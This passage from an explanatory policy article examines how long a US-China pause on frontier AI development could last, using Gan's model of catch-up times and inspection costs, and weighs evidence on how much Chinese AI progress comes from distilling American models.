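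Gan used the catch-up times to estimate how long an agreement could last. A country that secretly restarts gains an advantage if nobody catches it in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts too, and the race resumes. The less time the countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need, until the monitoring costs more than one of them gains from the agreement.

In the main example, the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, while doubling it means the countries never agree to pause. If the follower must match the leader's safety research, the agreement in the main example can last until about month 25, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. But comparing them shows that an agreement signed when China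 was a year from catching up might need stricter inspections later, even if neither country had built a better model.

A leader can also make such an agreement more easily with a follower that depends on copying. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries then couldn't even start an agreement at the monitoring cost in Gan's main example.

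### How much of the followers' progress comes from copying?

In Gan's fuller model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. This figure follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about a year, not from measurement. It is sensitive to both estimates. In the simple formula, with a 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. With a six-month lead and an eight-month catch-up time, it would be about 45%.

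The 81% isn't independent evidence that China would need a year to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimated a year partly because it already believed that much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans had discovered.

Gan notes that the calculation also implies that the follower's own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China if it tightened its chip limits, leaving China with about 9% of the American total. If Chinese researchers used their chips as effectively as American researchers do, Gan's figures would put the copied share a little below 60% and the catch-up time just under nine months.

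Officials and outside experts disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The US official quoted by Reuters called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but Toner and people familiar with Chinese developers doubted that. Toner added that public information doesn't show how much distillation helps. In April 2026, Chan said in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China that distillation campaigns do not fully explain Chinese developers' progress and can improve models only to a limited extent.

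Anthropic's position lies between these, since it also credits Chinese developers' talent and their access to American chips. If smuggled or rented chips explain much of their progress, that part would continue when the leader paused, because a follower can keep using the chips it already has.

Developers of reasoning models may not depend heavily on distillation. Answers from a stronger model give training a good start, but much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 research that this could work without example answers from another reasoning model, although the resulting model was less polished. A developer that lost access to Claude could therefore continue training reasoning models, but it would cost more.

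But followers can also use a leader's model in reinforcement learning. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, explains in *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* that a stronger model can grade a weaker one's attempts. Such grading matters little for arithmetic problems, whose answers a computer can check, but much more for tasks like rewriting a large program without breaking it. DeepSeek's campaign against Claude included this kind of grading.

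The think tank also argues that the effort Chinese companies put into distillation shows that it works. It cites an estimate that the three campaigns Anthropic described produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitated good answers. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

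This is good evidence that distillation is useful, but weaker evidence that followers need it. If the leader stopped improving its models, followers could pay experts to write training data instead, and their own research would speed up. Gan's formula uses the speed of a follower's own research after the halt, which may be higher than the speed while copying was easy.

But followers also learn from a leader in ways other than distillation. Toner mentions a hacker who took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023, and the former Google engineer charged in 2024, who was convicted in January 2026. Followers also learn from the papers that leaders publish, and these would stop during a pause too if the leader's researchers had no new capability results. Someone could therefore agree with Toner about distillation and still think that more than half of Chinese progress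 depends on the leader.

Researchers could measure the effect of distillation by training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. But according to the Center for a New American Security, outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract reasoning, but that could be because coding is easier to distill or because Chinese companies care more about it.

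The evidence fits a copied share of 50% about as well as one of 80%. With a six-month lead, a 50% share would allow a pause of roughly eight months, and an 80% share would allow roughly twelve. A government that wanted to stay ahead would be safer planning for eight, especially since followers would probably put more into their own research once the leader stopped.

Stronger defenses against distillation may soon provide a better test, because followers that depend on copying should fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. But Ahmed also cites chip limits as a cause. If the United States tightens those limits while its developers block distillation, a longer lead won't be enough to tell which of the two slowed China down.
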